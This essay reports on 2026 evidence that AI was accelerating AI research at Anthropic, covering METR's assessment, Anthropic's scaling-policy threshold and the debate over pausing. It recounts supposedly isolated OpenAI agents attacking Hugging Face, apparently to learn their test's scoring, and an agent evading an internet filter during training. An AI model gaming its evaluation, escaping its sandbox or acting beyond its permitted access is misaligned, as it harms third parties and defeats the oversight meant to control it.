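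In May, Anthropic promised to publish more about how far AI was speeding up its own work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It did so on 4 June in a post titled *When AI builds itself*. The post first presents the growth in task horizons, then adds internal figures. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The post warned that the trend pointed towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Jack Clark, one of the post's two authors, told Axios that he wanted lawmakers to understand the idea before they started hearing about it in earnest (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

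Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, and offered to pause if the other leading developers did the same and outsiders could check that they had. The State of Brand, which quotes this condition, says this kind of safety pledge demands the least of the company making it, because the verification systems don't exist and, by Anthropic's own account, could take well over a decade to build. At the recent rate, the task horizon would double 30 times in ten years, so an offer that depends on such systems is unlikely to restrain anyone in time.

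Verifying a pause would be difficult, though. A Chinese article on the post, 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, quotes the post's argument that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs have many other uses. Whoever cheated while others paused could also take the lead, which makes cheating more tempting than under most arms treaties.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

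The attack fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the ozone hole did. The public knew about the attack before the company responsible understood its own role, and establishing the cause did not take three years, as it did for scientists studying the ozone hole.

OpenAI's decision to pause some work is hard to classify, because its safety rules and the attack both gave it reason to pause and the public record does not show how much each contributed. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "critical" level in its safety rules, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. According to Axios, it announced on 18 August that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. If task horizons double every four months, even a complete two-week halt would leave them only about 8% shorter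 than they would otherwise have been.

The second pause was more clearly a response to something that had already gone wrong, though news reports differ on what. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and tool-using work with its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

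Between these two pauses, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Indian Express describes the essay as a response to the hacking incidents, while KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes it as a response to mounting concern about runaway AI. The two explanations are difficult to separate, because the attack was evidence that companies could already lose control of their agents, and the trend implied that later agents would be more capable.

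Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to having the outside evaluators. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, but Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, did not.

Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes. The voluntary accord Trump signed with six of them on 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Trump did not dispute the trend but objected to slowing American AI, so more evidence of fast progress might have strengthened his view.

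### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for AI that automates the company's research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), there are two ways to meet it, one of which is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company does not think it is close to having such a model.

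The other way is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline. Under the policy, Anthropic compares the pace with both what it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling caused only by more staff or computing power would not count. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

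This doubling is different from the doubling of a task horizon. A horizon that doubles every seven months is on a steady exponential trend, which on its own would never meet Anthropic's threshold. It would meet the threshold if the doubling time fell to three and a half months because AI was doing the research.

Anthropic can meet the threshold either by observing that the pace of progress has doubled or by expecting it to double. Including expectations matters because most of the evidence arrives late. Test scores show faster progress only after Anthropic has done the research behind it, much as hospital admissions in March 2020 reflected infections from more than a week earlier.

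In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its finding on automated research, because it relied on a survey of too few staff and overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. In August, Anthropic said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Benzinga (2026), the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement.

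### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Four METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 staff, according to extracts that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the data too sensitive.

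METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests. If the index rose by a points a year before October 2025 and has risen by b points a year since, the acceleration is

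b/a

METR estimated this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, affected the result. Anthropic's estimate without the newest models was about 1.7.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would therefore make Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be.

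METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that new staff, better data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but could not easily account for how long it lasted. The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or for a colleague to decide what to try next.

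METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

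The cuts make METR's independence more important. It takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. Mother Jones reports that one of the assessment's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's new rules would require someone in that situation to withdraw. METR said none of its employees owned Anthropic shares at the time, but it had acknowledged in May that some had strong social ties to people at AI companies. These connections are a reason to want a second group to see the same data, though they don't show that the estimate is wrong.

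### How strong the evidence is

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that part of the apparent acceleration was a single jump. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs tend to improve a model once without changing the pace afterwards. After allowing for that jump, he estimated the acceleration at about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted from the public version, and that the test scores were only the main evidence left in. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check without seeing the redacted evidence.

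METR noted that the index might exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to mark. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones, possibly because Anthropic was catching up.

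Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has since published more detailed data about itself. On a measure similar to METR's, its progress had sped up only slightly, although some employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. I think this is the strongest evidence against crediting AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI assistance had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, I would expect a clear effect at OpenAI, which also relies on it heavily. OpenAI may have been progressing faster to begin with, or using its models less effectively, but the public data aren't enough to tell.

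The evidence that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster is fairly good, since most of METR's alternative calculations also gave a factor of about two. The 80% share is much less certain, because METR had to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. As with the Ebola forecasts, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

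In its public report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. The public statement was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close the company was to a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

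Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not part of the investigation, read the November findings and thought Anthropic had crossed it by then. METR's margin of error was too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The dispute was also about how to read the rule, including which baseline to use and how much of the speed-up had to come from AI.

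Anthropic revised its share prospectus twice in about two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said that it probably did not meet the threshold. This is compatible with the other statement, which was about where the company expects its research to go. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had shared forecasts for future models with METR but redacted them from the public report.

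This is the closest any company came in 2026 to acting on a projection under a rule it had written in advance. Zinner found the passage in the prospectus but no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

### What followed the declaration

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy lists plans for more ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and records of all critical development work, which AI would search for suspicious actions by people or other AI systems. In the policy, Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On 10 November Anthropic said it was still evaluating what the declaration implied.

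In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay.

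If horizons double every four months and every later model is also six weeks late, Anthropic's task horizon on any given date will be about a fifth shorter than it would have been without the delays. That is a small change to the trend, but it matters more commercially because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Amodei also announced a trial rule that directly limits the use of AI to speed up AI research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it after internal clearance. He wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training about one or two months apart. At that pace, a model would often have a successor before a 60- to 90-day wait ended, while the 14-day wait will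 have much less effect.

His other proposals for legislation include compulsory risk assessments, independent testing that regulators could use to block a model, limits on capability unless safety improves along with it, and a requirement that companies give evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic is voluntarily giving six METR staff this kind of access. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully provided it, because both are protecting trade secrets.

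### Arguments for and against slowing down

Several forecasters responded to METR's assessment by calling for a pause. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, called in a personal capacity for a pause until safety and security are much better. They argue that each model helps produce the next one sooner, so researchers have less and less time to test a model before relying on it. If they are right, a company that waits for proof will have the least time to respond.

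Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that an authoritarian state might take the lead if democracies stopped, but he puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones, which leaves room for a delay of weeks. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and has promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer could. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how Anthropic would know if it stopped being true. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened.

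A slowdown would also postpone benefits. Clark hopes that AI will speed up work in biology and medicine, and Rodriguez notes that AI has already helped settle a mathematical problem open for 87 years. The weight these benefits deserve depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which neither task horizons nor METR's assessment can establish.

Others doubt the premise. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were joining a "hype train", according to Scientific American. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he expected AI to keep progressing and saw no cause for concern. Mother Jones points out that recent gains have come with huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but weaker reasons to oppose a 14-day waiting period, which does little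 harm if the sceptics are right.

### Reasons on paper and actual motives

Anthropic's decisions coincided with one of the largest share sales in history. On 10 November, the day of the declaration, it set a price range that valued the company at up to about $1.02 trillion. The offering and a private sale to business partners could together raise up to $90.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The company also disclosed $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

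The prospectus contains conflicting aims. The founders acknowledged in a letter to investors that developing AI safely might require slowing its progress, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

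The declaration of 10 November therefore has several plausible explanations. Anthropic may have applied its safety rule honestly. It also had a legal reason to speak, because American law can make a company liable for omitting important facts from a prospectus. And news that Claude was speeding up the company's research could attract investors as easily as alarm them. Critics have long suspected Anthropic of using warnings as marketing, or to bring regulation down on its competitors. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, thinks an AI company has no single motive, because its lawyers, its researchers and the people who fear the technology want different things.

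We cannot tell from public documents which of these explanations is right. We know why British ministers waited in March 2020 mainly because an inquiry obtained their minutes and emails. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena could give legislators the evidence missing from METR's public report, and perhaps the company's internal discussions.
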